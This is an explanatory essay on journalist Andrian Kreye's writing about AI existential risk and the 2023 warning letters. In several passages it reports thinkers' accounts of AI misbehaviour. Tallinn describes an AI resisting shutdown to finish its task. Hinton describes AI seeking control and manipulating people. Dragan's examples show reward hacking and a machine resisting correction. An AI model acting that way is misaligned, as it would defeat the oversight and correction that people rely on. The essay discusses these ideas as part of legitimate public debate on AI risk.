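# Andrian Kreye on AI existential risk and the warning letters of 2023

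## Who is Andrian Kreye, and what did the warnings of 2023 say?

Andrian Kreye is a German journalist who has reported on digital technology since 1989. From 2007 to 2020 he ran the Feuilleton, the culture and debate section of the Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, for some of those years with a colleague. In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, some scientists and company heads publicly warned that artificial intelligence might slip out of human control or even end humanity. Some people thought these warnings were sincere and well founded, others thought they distracted from damage that digital technology was already doing, and still others thought they served the companies building AI. Which of these views did Kreye hold?

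### The reporter and his paper

Kreye came to the subject reluctantly. In the spring of 1989 he had been living in New York for a year as a correspondent for Tempo, a German monthly that took pop and fashion as seriously as politics. He had just published his first reports on street gangs in Los Angeles and the drug war in Colombia. Kreye (2024) recalls in *Der Geist aus der Maschine* ("The Ghost from the Machine") that he did not want to visit "these computer people" at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He thought of computers as office machines. He faxed his articles to Germany and kept the instructions for his modem somewhere in a kitchen cupboard.

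He went anyway. Nicholas Negroponte, the computer scientist who had founded the lab in 1985, was convinced that the telephone, newspapers, film and television would merge into a single medium centred on the computer. He had programmers working with designers, sociologists and artists to bring that about. The researchers showed Kreye plans for a newspaper that would sort itself for each reader, for touchscreens, and for a system called the Back Seat Driver that was meant to steer a car without human help. Kreye writes that he understood nothing at the time, but he now dates the start of the digital society to that place and those years.

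He kept working as a correspondent in the United States until 2006, and in 2007 he moved to Germany to take over the Feuilleton. Edge's profile *Andrian Kreye* lists books on minority cultures in the United States, on New York before and after the attacks of 2001, and on war and crisis zones such as Bosnia, Rwanda and Sudan. Edge is the literary agent John Brockman's forum for debate among scientists, writers and artists. Its editors call Kreye a longtime contributor in a note to *We Are in the Presence of a Formidable Creature* (2017), a report on AI that he wrote from London. In *The Overdue Debate*, Kreye announced that the Feuilleton would print a series of essays on AI from Brockman's roundtables, together with replies from German and European intellectuals.

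His first book on AI, *Macht euch die Maschinen untertan* (roughly "Subdue the machines"), came out in October 2018, according to the biography accompanying his TEDx talk of the same name (2018). The following year he won the Theodor Wolff Prize, a leading German journalism award, for his work on AI. He has been editor-at-large and columnist at the paper since autumn 2020. DLD, a Munich innovation conference where he appeared on stage as recently as January 2025, also lists him as editor-at-large on its page *Andrian Kreye*.

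Of Kreye's works, *Der Geist aus der Maschine* (Heyne, Munich, 2024) comes closest to answering the question, because he wrote it after the warnings and its preface puts people's concrete fears ahead of talk of the end of the world. Kreye describes the book as a history of the digital society based on a reporter's experience rather than a historian's analysis, and most of its 24 chapters cover subjects other than risk, such as the early internet, Facebook, surveillance and online hatred.

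### Three warnings

The first warning, the pause letter, is dated 22 March 2023 and made headlines a week later. It came from the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest language model, then about two weeks old. The institute wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, every important developer to take part, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly.

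This was a narrower request than many headlines suggested. Two days after the first reports, the Future of Life Institute stressed in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that research in general and the use of products already on the market could continue. The letter was also vague on points that needed to be exact. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that it did not define a model's "power" or include a method for verifying that anyone had stopped.

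The institute gave its reasons as questions. It asked whether people wanted machines to fill their information channels with propaganda, and whether they wanted to automate every job, including the ones people find fulfilling. These two questions concern harms that were close at hand in 2023. It also asked whether people wanted to build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them, and whether they wanted to risk losing control of their civilisation. These concern existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Loss of control here means that people can no longer direct or correct the AI systems they depend on. The institute added that such decisions did not belong to "unelected tech leaders".

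Besides warning about runaway machines, the letter proposed a good deal of ordinary regulatory policy. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for advanced systems, with outside auditors to check them. Over the same period, the institute wanted lawmakers to work on new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes, watermarks to help people tell synthetic material from real, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

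More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported that the name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had appeared on the early list and then disappeared, and that *Time* could not confirm every signature. The total eventually passed 30,000. The companies did not pause, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, the institute's own account a year later, concluded that they had if anything sped up, although governments had held a first global summit on AI safety and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act.

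The second warning came from Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, who announced in early May 2023 that he was leaving Google, where he had been a vice president. Hinton had shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on neural networks, the method behind models such as GPT-4. He left partly because of his age and partly, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

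Hinton had long supposed that computer models were weaker than the brain, but two observations changed his mind. The new models had far fewer connections than a brain, yet by his reckoning they knew a thousand times as much as any person. Also, many copies of one model can run on different machines and share whatever any of them learns, while a person who has mastered quantum mechanics has to teach it to the next person slowly and painfully.

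Hinton feared misinformation in the near term, but his larger fear was about AI systems that can set their own subgoals. He thought some versions of ChatGPT could already do this, and that sooner or later someone would give these systems the ability. Such a system would find that gaining more control helps it reach almost any other goal. If it were also much cleverer than people, it could manipulate them into acting for it, even if it could not act in the physical world itself. The argument does not depend on the machine being malicious, only on the systems becoming much cleverer than we are and on nobody finding a way to keep their goals in line with ours. Hinton said he had no solution to offer. He shared the pause letter's deepest fear and thought that stopping development might be rational, but he considered it naive to expect this, given the competition between companies and between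 countries.

The third warning, the extinction statement of 30 May 2023, was the shortest. It is a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, stating that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton and Bengio, as well as the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta, Facebook's parent company, signed, and neither did Yann LeCun, the Meta scientist who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

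The center kept the statement short on purpose. In a preamble that DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it explained that people were discussing many risks from AI but could find it hard to speak up about the most severe ones. A short statement was meant to overcome that difficulty and show how many experts took those risks seriously. But as DW noted, the statement did not specify the dangers, how to reduce them or who should do so. That made it easy to sign. It committed Altman to nothing in particular, whereas the pause letter would have halted the next round of training at OpenAI.

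### Alarm, distraction, strategy

On the alarm reading, the warnings were both sincere and well founded. Hinton is the clearest example from 2023 of someone who held this view, and his sincerity is hard to doubt. He had just given up his post, he had no product to sell, and he said he did not think Google had done anything wrong. But his sincerity doesn't establish whether he was right about the machines.

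On the distraction reading, such warnings draw public attention away from present harms, meaning the damage that digital technology already does or is close to doing, such as false news, lost jobs, discrimination and surveillance. Urs Gasser, who holds a chair in public policy and technology at the Technical University of Munich, made this case within days of the pause letter in TUM's interview *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023). He argued that the letter's references to artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, drew attention from the products then entering the market. He also said that its focus on the successors of GPT-4 passed over misinformation and bias in the chatbot people were already using, and that its spectacular demand obscured the tools regulators already had. As examples of these tools, he mentioned a 70-page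 American guideline on finding and managing bias and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which come with more than 400 tools for putting them into practice.

He granted that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful systems so that they would always be reliable and harmless. But he argued that a pause wouldn't help, since no one could enforce it worldwide or put the proposed rules in place within six months. He preferred to ban some uses outright, such as autonomous weapons, and to manage the risks of everything else from development through to use.

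Part of this criticism is mistaken, because the pause letter included questions about propaganda and jobs, and its list of policies overlaps with Gasser's own, including independent audits. Gary Marcus, a writer on AI who signed it, told Perrigo that he saw serious risks both near and far. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, likewise named misinformation and malicious use as immediate dangers in the press release for the extinction statement. But Gasser can reply that what counts is what the public hears, and that it will hear "superintelligence" before "audit". An interview in the first week of April could not have proved that claim about public attention. The linguist Emily Bender had a more personal complaint. The institute had cited a paper of hers on the dangers of large language models as evidence in its first footnote. She answered that those dangers were about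 the concentration of power, oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and to nature, and had never been about AI that was "too powerful".

According to the strategy reading, the warnings served the companies' interests. Among the first critics, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, came closest to this view. He suspected that the pause letter would "benefit the companies that it is supposed to regulate" and not society, though he did not accuse the signatories of planning this. He also held much of the distraction reading, since he thought the letter fed the hype about AI and made it harder to deal with harms that were already occurring. The two readings are compatible, and neither strictly excludes alarm, since a danger can be real and still be useful to somebody.

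The strategy reading explains the motives behind the extinction statement better than those behind the pause letter. The heads of the leading laboratories signed the statement, and one of them had recently shown the limits of his support for regulation. DW recalled that Altman, after frequent calls for rules, had threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe over the planned AI Act, and then partly retreated. The pause letter asked those same laboratories to stop their most valuable work, and in its first days no OpenAI employee had signed it. Self-interest could still explain a few of its 30,000 signatures. Musk had fallen out with OpenAI years before, and another signatory, Emad Mostaque, ran a competing AI company that stood to gain if the leader paused.

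The suspicion persisted after the letters. In September 2026, when AI companies were themselves asking for a slower pace, Lagozinski (2026) reported in *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz*, an article for the Berlin daily taz, that experts did not think the companies were acting out of altruism.

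## How did Kreye write about the dangers of AI before 2023?

At least eight years before the pause letter, Kreye considered and rejected the idea that machines might destroy humanity. He had also heard Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark, two founders of the institute behind the letter, speak about AI and had reported their remarks to his readers.

### A John Henry moment

John Brockman asked the contributors to Edge one question a year, and in 2015 he asked what they thought about machines that think. Boing Boing's *Very big thinkers ponder* (2015) quotes part of his introduction, which mentions a recent warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the "existential risks" that superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any human, might pose. Contributors therefore knew that extinction was part of the subject. The contributors listed in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015)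 include Tallinn, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written *Superintelligence*, as well as Demis Hassabis, who signed the extinction statement eight years later.

Kreye (2015), in *A John Henry Moment*, compared the popular debate about AI to a religion with two dogmas, the hope for a singularity, when an artificial mind superior to ours awakens, and the fear that thinking machines would dominate and finally destroy mankind. He thought both distracted from what AI was about to do to office workers. John Henry is a steel driver in an American folk tale who beats a steam hammer in a drilling contest and dies from the effort. Kreye expected office workers of middling skill to lose to machines without his heroism and end up as "a sad statistic".

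Kreye was therefore describing these ideas about AI as a distraction eight years before the 2023 letters. His argument differs a little from Urs Gasser's complaint about the pause letter, because Kreye objected to the hope as much as to the fear. He was also writing about films, novels and the beliefs of Silicon Valley, whereas Gasser was criticising people who wanted a particular policy.

Kreye put the danger that machines would "develop an evil consciousness and turn against mankind" at nil, for two reasons. Human intelligence took billions of years to evolve, he argued, and AI does not have that long, so it will go on mimicking human nature. He also thought that people who imagine cruel machines are projecting their own cruelty onto them. He believed AI could still do harm, because machines could already do much of the work of surveillance, warfare and torture better than people, having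 no emotions or conflicting values and never tiring, but he expected institutions to give the orders.

Tallinn described a different danger in an interview with the Süddeutsche Zeitung in about 2016. Worldcrunch published the interview in English without naming the interviewer, who may or may not have been Kreye. Tallinn compared people in a world with superior AI to gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans do to their habitat. He said that an AI would not care about its own survival, only about doing its job. But if it worked out that it couldn't do the job once switched off, it would find ways to prevent that. This danger doesn't require an evil consciousness, so Kreye's "nil" doesn't address it.

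Kreye's own section of the paper had already published a range of opinions. On 16 January 2015 the Süddeutsche Zeitung (2015) filled a page of the Feuilleton with answers to Brockman's question, though Kreye's was not among them. The psychologist Susan Blackmore wrote that people would not control the thinking machines and could not be sure that the machines would look after them. Peter Norvig, then research director at Google, agreed with the pessimists that nobody knows how to build complex AI systems safely, but added that the same is true of complex systems without AI. The linguist Daniel Everett came closest to Kreye's view. He thought the fear of machine control was the religious idea of a soul in scientific language, and that it got in the way of real understanding.

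### London, October 2017

In October 2017 Kreye flew to London for a "marathon" on AI, one of the twelve-hour events at which Hans Ulrich Obrist of the Serpentine Gallery brings together clever people with no connection to one another. Kreye's report ran on the front page of the weekend edition, and Edge published an excerpt in English.

It opens with the djinn, the wish-granting spirit of smokeless fire from the *1001 Nights*. The novelist Adam Thirlwell and the literary scholar Marina Warner had wondered aloud whether the djinn was the right symbol for the new digital forces. Whoever frees a djinn does not know what its powers can do and may not be able to control it. Kreye called the approach "just right".

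Kreye approved of the djinn image for a reason to do with language. He thought literature supplies the images that make a technology comprehensible, as William Gibson's "cyberspace" had done for the internet. The librarian Jean Armour Polly had done something similar with "surfing", which made a tedious search sound like Californian leisure. Kreye left open what the djinn would do, so his approval need not mean he agreed that AI might escape control.

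The phrase in his headline, "a formidable creature", came from Murray Shanahan, a researcher in robotics and cognition who had advised on the film *Ex Machina*. Shanahan showed a diagram relating human consciousness to that of animals, plants, rocks and planets, and wanted to find a place in it for AI. His example was the second game of the Go match between the human champion Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo. With its 37th move, AlphaGo did something no human player had ever done, and the move decided the game. Shanahan concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI with human traits.

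In 2015, Kreye had given a similar warning against judging machines by human traits, but he found it reassuring because he thought cruelty was human and machines would not have it. Shanahan's version is less reassuring because, if human traits are a poor guide to such a creature, a lack of human cruelty does not show that it is harmless.

Kreye found the discussion that Brockman moderated the most interesting part of the day. Andrew Blake, the director of the Alan Turing Institute, called AI an incredibly exciting intellectual adventure and did not want horror scenarios to hold it back. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and president of the Royal Society, recalled that the first industrial revolution had brought three generations of enormous poverty as well as progress. He said humanity had no idea what automating mental work would lead to. Tallinn said that the nuclear industry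 had declined because it played down its risks, and that with AI "we can only lose" unless people dealt with the uncertainties soon.

Tallinn's argument should appeal even to someone who cares only about the success of AI, since an industry that hides its dangers may lose public support. Tallinn also knew the industry from the inside. His profile at LCFI, a research centre on the future of intelligence, describes him as a former investor in and director of DeepMind and a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Kreye told his readers that Tallinn had made a good part of his fortune in AI research, but did not use this to cast doubt on the warning.

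Kreye also did not say which of the three was right. The English text ends with Tallinn, and reporters often end with the speaker they found most convincing. But Edge printed only an excerpt, and the German article may continue past that point.

### The machines that were already there

A year later, Kreye took a side in a long article, "Berührungspunkte" ("Points of Contact"), which the Süddeutsche Zeitung printed on 24 November 2018, a few weeks after his first book on AI came out. The article is his most detailed treatment of the question from these years. BDZV (2019), the association of German newspaper publishers, reprinted it with the other nominees for the Theodor Wolff Prize.

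He began with the extremes. In Vancouver he had listened to the futurist Ray Kurzweil tell about fifty invited guests that people would merge with intelligent technology in the 2030s. At the other end he placed Hawking and Elon Musk, who predicted humanity's downfall. Both camps reminded Kreye of the Book of Revelation, with its apocalypse for the world and its rapture for the faithful. (He would still sort the debate into two such camps in his 2024 book.)

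He added that people had misquoted Hawking, who had named the destruction of humanity as one possibility among several and had said that we simply don't know. This is only half right, because Hawking had told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and Brockman had included that warning in his introduction to the question Kreye answered.

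Kreye proposed judging what AI might become by looking at what it could already do. He went to Rome, where a small university team was teaching software to read medieval manuscripts from the Vatican's archive. The program went through more than 15,000 steps to recognise one Latin word, and 600 school pupils had identified five million characters to train it. Kreye wondered whether anyone who had watched this might face the talk of superhuman machines calmly. He also noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, which would cost less than 20 dollars a year in the United States, while a supercomputer with similar processing power would need a billion dollars' worth of electricity.

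His last reason was that machines would never be conscious, because they lack experience and emotion. He thought AI would never be more than "the karaoke machine of human intelligence". The visit to Rome is good reporting, but one team's difficulty with one task in 2018 can't show how quickly the whole field was moving.

Kreye worried most about AI with a narrow task and extreme power to carry it out. Facebook and Twitter, he wrote, had meant well when they designed their algorithms to connect as many people as possible and keep them on the site long enough to see advertisements. But the algorithms promoted fear, hatred and malice, the emotions that hold people at a screen longest. He blamed the algorithms for the rise of populists in Europe and the United States, for helping Jair Bolsonaro to power in Brazil, and for inciting lynch mobs in Myanmar, India and Mexico. It therefore mattered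 little to him whether AI ever came close to human thought. He called the fear of an AI apocalypse as unrealistic as the hope for superhumans, but he thought that underestimating the next phase of digitisation would be about as irresponsible as ignoring climate change.

Kreye had described the mechanism that worried Tallinn: people give a machine a goal, and the machine pursues it relentlessly, causing great harm without malice or awareness. Tallinn applied this to machines smarter than their makers, but Kreye applied it only to social media because he did not believe that such machines were coming.

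He also wrote about money, but in connection with the optimists. On the American west coast, he wrote, the prophets of a glorious future were also scouts for the next gold rush, and investors were chasing AI like a pack of hounds. He quoted an estimate from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI would add more than 15 trillion dollars to the world's output by 2030. He did not suggest anywhere in the article that predictions of doom might be good for business, an idea found in the later strategy reading.

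The article ends hopefully. John Cohn, a scientist at IBM, told Kreye that early rules could prevent a harmful superintelligence, and that the shared infrastructure had a watchdog to catch an AI that ran wild. Kreye praised the guidelines that leading researchers and entrepreneurs had drawn up at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, calling them a kind of philosophical source code for the technology. The Future of Life Institute had organised the meeting, and one of the guidelines was to plan against "catastrophic or existential risks". Kreye didn't remark that the guidelines treated as serious a danger he had just called unrealistic.

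Kreye won the prize in June 2019 for his article "Berührungspunkte", in a category on threats to democracy. The jury particularly liked his deliberately calm and therefore untypical approach to AI, according to BDZV's *Theodor-Wolff-Preise 2019* (2019). Edge credits his newspaper series in its headline about the award, but BDZV names only the article.

### A debate in the Feuilleton

That series had begun on 15 March 2019 with "The Overdue Debate", in which Kreye introduced other people's essays. He wrote that the possibilities of AI exceed even the imagination of scientists, whether or not machines ever develop consciousness and free will. He also wanted the natural sciences and the humanities to think together about machines that learn and decide for themselves. Four months earlier, he had ruled out conscious machines. In the introduction he left the possibility open, but such a passing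 remark is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

The rest is reporting, mostly from an evening of five-minute talks that Brockman arranged at the Brattle Theatre in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Tegmark compared AI to a missile that humans must control precisely. Kreye gave this comparison one sentence and did not comment on it. It appears between the psychologist Alison Gopnik's remark that four-year-olds are fitter than any AI and Stephen Wolfram's enthusiasm for the technology's almost unlimited possibilities. Kreye went to the dinner afterwards but does not mention talking to Tegmark there.

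The authors he then published disagreed widely. The first piece, by the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, ran under a line saying that readers should not be afraid of almighty machines. Within two weeks, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that AI forces people to act if they do not want to lose control. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis argued that states and corporations are already a kind of superintelligence and do not always act in people's interests. Ramakrishnan wrote in July that humans had begun to lose control long ago, since machines already make people do things, take their jobs and become harder to understand. European authors replied, including an AI ethics expert from Vienna in *Der Mensch ein Fehler* ("The Human Being, an Error").

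The translated essays came from Brockman's collection *Possible Minds*, which includes chapters by Tegmark, Tallinn and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also warned about uncontrollable AI. Edge lists eleven essays from the series, none of them by these three, though the list may be incomplete.

Anca Dragan, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the technical core of the worry to readers of the Feuilleton. Engineers define a robot's task by a reward, she said, and the robot chooses whatever actions earn the most. But people are bad at writing down what they want. A program in a racing game found a loophole that let it collect points forever without winning the race. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dust it sucks up may blow the dust out again to suck up more. Dragan added that such a machine might even resist correction, since that would lower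 its reward. She proposed building robots that treat their instructions as evidence of what people want, and that keep asking. She did not extend the argument to human extinction, and she expected robots designed this way to make people's lives considerably better.

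## What has Kreye said about AI ending humanity since the warnings appeared?

Kreye has been a columnist at the Süddeutsche Zeitung since before the warnings appeared, so he probably commented on them there. But no article of his has been found on the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google, the extinction statement or the 2025 appeal to prohibit superintelligence. The two later articles that have been found are about other aspects of AI. According to the German press review Perlentaucher, he reported in September 2025 that the AI company Anthropic would soon pay 3,000 euros each to 500,000 authors whose books it had illegally used to train its model Claude. DLD's tribute to Alexander Kluge, the German filmmaker who died in March 2026 at the age of 94, mentions an essay in which Kreye told readers of his paper that AI was Kluge's "last adventure". Two articles are far too few to show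 which AI topics he has not covered.

Since the warnings appeared, Kreye has written most clearly about AI ending humanity in the preface to his 2024 book, *Der Geist aus der Maschine*. He gives the subject only a few sentences, in an argument about something else.

### A monster, a meteorite or a weapon

Kreye opens the preface as he is about to visit a laboratory on Lake Geneva where scientists run an AI on human cells instead of silicon chips. He will then see a professor in Munich who makes synthetic DNA that may one day replace hard disks. He wonders when his life turned into a science-fiction novel, and traces the latest acceleration to the autumn of 2022, when a few programmers at OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT to the public. Others had built similar programs, he writes, but only OpenAI didn't care that they were too immature for mass release. He writes that AI used to be safely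 confined to screens but is now entering every part of human life, even people's heads, and can act on its own.

Kreye sounds less alarmist when he turns to people's fears. Almost half of Germans are afraid of AI, he writes, as are more than half of Americans, up from a third three years earlier. He says these fears have little to do with science fiction, even though some AI pioneers describe horror scenarios in which humanity and the world end, as though AI were "a monster, a meteorite or a weapon of mass destruction" rather than a technology.

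Kreye very likely had the warnings of 2023 in mind, but he doesn't say which pioneers or scenarios he means, so this is an inference from his wording and the date. His mention of a weapon of mass destruction suggests the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety announced under a headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". "Pioneers" also fits Hinton and Bengio, who both signed the statement, much better than Musk or Altman.

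Kreye complains that the pioneers put AI in the wrong category. A monster has a will of its own and nobody is to blame for a meteorite, but a technology has makers and owners, and governments can regulate what they do with it. The third comparison, to a nuclear bomb, fits this complaint less well because people also make, own and regulate bombs. A signatory of the extinction statement could agree that AI is a technology and add that it is dangerous. Kreye might reply that engineers design bombs to kill and chatbots to be useful, but he doesn't discuss this.

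He then writes that the end of humanity is the least of people's worries about AI. He refers to research by the Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, and by the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation. He says people fear losing control, losing their jobs and growing social injustice, along with false news, digital attacks and autonomous weapons. He considers these fears justified because digital technologies have been making all these problems worse for some time.

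This claim is about what worries people, not how likely the worst case is. It is hard to check from the preface, because Kreye gives figures there for fear of AI in general but none for fear of extinction.

Kreye puts loss of control first on his list of justified fears. The pause letter raised the same fear, which makes it harder to set him squarely against it. The German word he uses, *Kontrollverlust*, can mean what the letter meant, but it can also mean something more ordinary, such as having no say over one's data or over a program's decision about one's loan. His reason for calling the fears justified favours the ordinary meaning, because digital technology may have been eroding people's say over their own affairs for years, whereas Kreye does not think it has been bringing about a machine takeover all that time.

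Kreye makes a similar point in one of his chapter summaries, where he describes Facebook as a "machine from hell" that Mark Zuckerberg built and lost control of long ago. This is close to the loss of control the pause letter was about, because even the owner can no longer steer the system, but the system is a social network that nobody would call superintelligent. The next chapter, according to its summary, covers how Facebook's algorithms fuelled a genocide in South-East Asia.

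Kreye's second explanation for people's fears is that they are symptoms of a "future shock" like the one that sociologists and futurists diagnosed in the 1970s, when events were also moving too fast for people. He thinks technical progress is now about as fast as it was then and is again speeding up the dissolution of institutions. Machines are taking over mental work, and even emotions are turning into packets of data that a computer can process.

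It matters which explanation is right, because if the fears are justified, somebody should deal with their causes, whereas a shock may pass as people get used to the new machines. Kreye seems to believe both. To reassure his readers, he points out that AI is a technology from the 1950s and says that models which act independently and help produce texts, images and videos have existed for more than ten years. He concludes that humanity is not unprepared. The ten-year figure is generous, since Google researchers published the design behind ChatGPT only in 2017.

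### What Hawking did not know

Kreye says he will leave readers to draw their own conclusions from the history he tells, except that he is certain nobody needs to be afraid of digitisation or AI. He argues that thirty years, though only a moment in human history and a single generation in a family's, were long enough for people to gain experience with the new technologies.

Kreye says problems come mainly from misunderstandings, and he gives two examples. The first is the slogan "Information wants to be free", which people took to mean that information should cost nothing, with ruinous results for whole industries and above all for culture. The slogan comes from a remark that Stewart Brand, a leading figure of the hippie movement and later of digital culture, made at the first hackers' conference in 1984. Brand, sitting at a table with John Brockman, said that information wants to be expensive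 because it is so valuable, and also wants to be free because distributing it keeps getting cheaper. According to Kreye, Brand was describing a conflict, but other people adopted only the second half as a creed.

The second example is Stephen Hawking. Kreye had already complained in 2018 that people misquoted the physicist, and in the preface he gives the point much more weight. Most people, he writes, quoted Hawking as if he had warned of humanity's imminent end through AI. In truth Hawking was stating a basic principle of science, that nobody can know anything for certain until somebody has proved it. (Hawking's words to the BBC in 2014 still count against this account.)

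As evidence, Kreye quotes at length from Hawking's 2017 appearance at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, a few months before Hawking died. Hawking said that success in creating AI might be the greatest event in the history of civilisation or the worst, and that we don't know which, so we cannot say whether AI will help, ignore, sideline or destroy us. He said it could be the worst if people did not learn to prepare for the risks and avoid them. He mentioned autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, and lasting damage to the economy. He ended by calling himself an optimist.

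Kreye comments, "That is still exactly how it is." He writes that nobody knows whether AI will harm humanity or enable the progress that solves its great problems, such as climate change, disease and the plundering of natural resources.

In 2015 Kreye put the danger of machines turning against mankind at nil, and in 2018 he called the fear of an AI apocalypse unrealistic. In the preface, he quotes a list of possible outcomes, one of which is that AI destroys us, and says that this is still how things stand. He may not have meant to go so far. His paraphrase replaces "destroy" with the milder "harm", and the nil of 2015 applied to machines with an evil consciousness, which he could still rule out while admitting that he can't foresee everything else. But read plainly, the passage leaves the outcome open, which he had not conceded in 2015.

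If nobody knows whether AI will harm humanity, Kreye can't know that there is nothing to fear, yet this is his one certainty. The most charitable reading is that he is giving advice about a state of mind rather than making a forecast. He closes by writing that the past three and a half decades contain enough to take away people's fear and sharpen their caution, which supports this reading.

On that reading, the preface is closer to the warnings than its remark about monsters suggests. Hawking was optimistic on the condition that people learn to prepare for the risks, and the signatories of the extinction statement were asking governments to treat the worst of those risks as a priority. Kreye agrees with Hawking but scorns the pioneers, and he doesn't explain how they differ, apart from the pioneers' vivid language.

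### The East India Company

Kreye's preface devotes far more space to tech companies than to the end of the world. He calls the digital society the triumph of a very small group of men who piled up more wealth than anyone before them. He compares Silicon Valley to the East India Company, a trading company that conquered much of India for Britain. At its height around 1800, he writes, it had more wealth than the Crown and a larger army, with 200,000 soldiers. The Crown then stepped in, mostly with laws.

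He thinks the digital industry has reached a similar point. In 2021 Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the parent companies of Facebook and Google together took in $1.4 trillion, while the American military budget for 2022 was $766 billion. He writes that it is no wonder nations as well as people are afraid of this power. He notes the first moves by the American government and European lawmakers, and some resistance among users.

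The figures do not support his claim that the industry is richer than the country it operates from. They compare the sales of five companies with one item in the government's budget, and the whole American economy is many times larger than either. Amazon also has no soldiers of its own, unlike the East India Company.

Still, the comparison shows that Kreye sees the danger in companies powerful enough to frighten nations, and its remedy is the one the British Crown used. He and the Future of Life Institute are close on this point, since nothing in his preface contradicts the pause letter's passages on unelected tech leaders and new regulators.

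In the first chapter he explains how computer research became a business. During the Cold War the American military paid for basic research and was willing to wait for results. When Danny Hillis, a student of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, built a supercomputer out of 64,000 linked processors, only the Pentagon's research agency showed interest. It wanted AI that could recognise targets and obey spoken commands. After the Cold War the money came from corporations and start-ups, whose shareholders were unwilling to wait for results that might never come. Kreye writes that many scientists stopped hoping for a eureka moment and hoped instead for an idea that would take them to the stock exchange. Soon the companies were selling habits instead of objects.

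### Fairy dust

Kreye comes closest to calling talk about AI a distraction in a passage about the term "artificial intelligence", also in the first chapter. By his account, the computer scientist John McCarthy invented the term in 1955 for a grant application to the Rockefeller Foundation. McCarthy wanted to hold a conference at Dartmouth about a method that Minsky had developed, whose name contained the words "stochastic", "neural", "analog" and "reinforcement". No committee would have understood that name, let alone the public, whereas "artificial intelligence" sounded like science fiction and an act of creation.

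Minsky's machine was much humbler than the new name. He built it at Princeton in 1951 from vacuum tubes, electric motors and parts of a wartime bomber's autopilot, all mounted on a wooden board. Its forty artificial nerve cells learned to find a way through a virtual maze, like a rat looking for food. After each correct move, the machine received a reward and its cells stored the result. Kreye writes that it was the first machine to develop something like behaviour, then corrects himself, saying that this is at least the impression AI still makes on people.

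Kreye calls McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence" the first cloud of "fairy dust" with which the digital world distracted people from the fact that they were submitting to rigid procedures of sorting and calculating. He adds that the term was much more than a sales pitch for a grant, and that it began the "mystification of a technology".

Kreye doesn't extend this argument to the 2023 warnings in that chapter, though it would be easy to do. If the name alone makes people see a mind where there is only statistics, then a warning that this mind might wipe them out adds to the mystification. But the people he accuses of spreading fairy dust were promising too much, and he says Minsky's field mostly promised far more than it could deliver. Hinton and Bengio were warning people about the dangers of their own life's work, which is hard to explain as an attempt to sell it.

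One of the book's three epigraphs suggests that Kreye had the current debate in mind. It is a 2023 remark by Emily Bender, one of the pause letter's critics, who thinks the discussion would become much clearer if people replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "automation". Kreye seems to have taken the advice, because he called his chapter on the AI debate "Automation". In the preface he also mentions Bender as a critic, along with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who are both known for their work on harms that digital companies already cause. But he names them to explain why his history has so few women in leading roles, rather than to side with them.

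Kreye is not a consistent debunker either. The epigraph just before Bender's is David Bowie's 1999 remark that the internet is an alien life form. In the first chapter, Kreye writes of a "new form of life" in the silicon hearts of the machines, and his book's title refers to a ghost. He also knows that outlandish predictions about computers can come true. He makes fun of Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who dismissed predictions of online shopping and remote work as nonsense in *Newsweek* in 1995, and writes that Nicholas Negroponte's forecasts often sounded like megalomania but that in hindsight Negroponte was "damn right".

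### Euphorics and apocalyptics

The book's table of contents describes each chapter in a sentence or so, and a few of these descriptions bear on the warnings. In the chapter "Automation", Kreye tells how the debate about AI split into camps of "euphorics" and "apocalyptics" twenty years before the boom in thinking machines, and took on religious features "which it never shed again". He had compared both camps to believers in 2015 and 2018, before Hinton changed his mind and before ChatGPT was released. He still thought the comparison fitted in 2024, after leading scientists in the field had warned of extinction.

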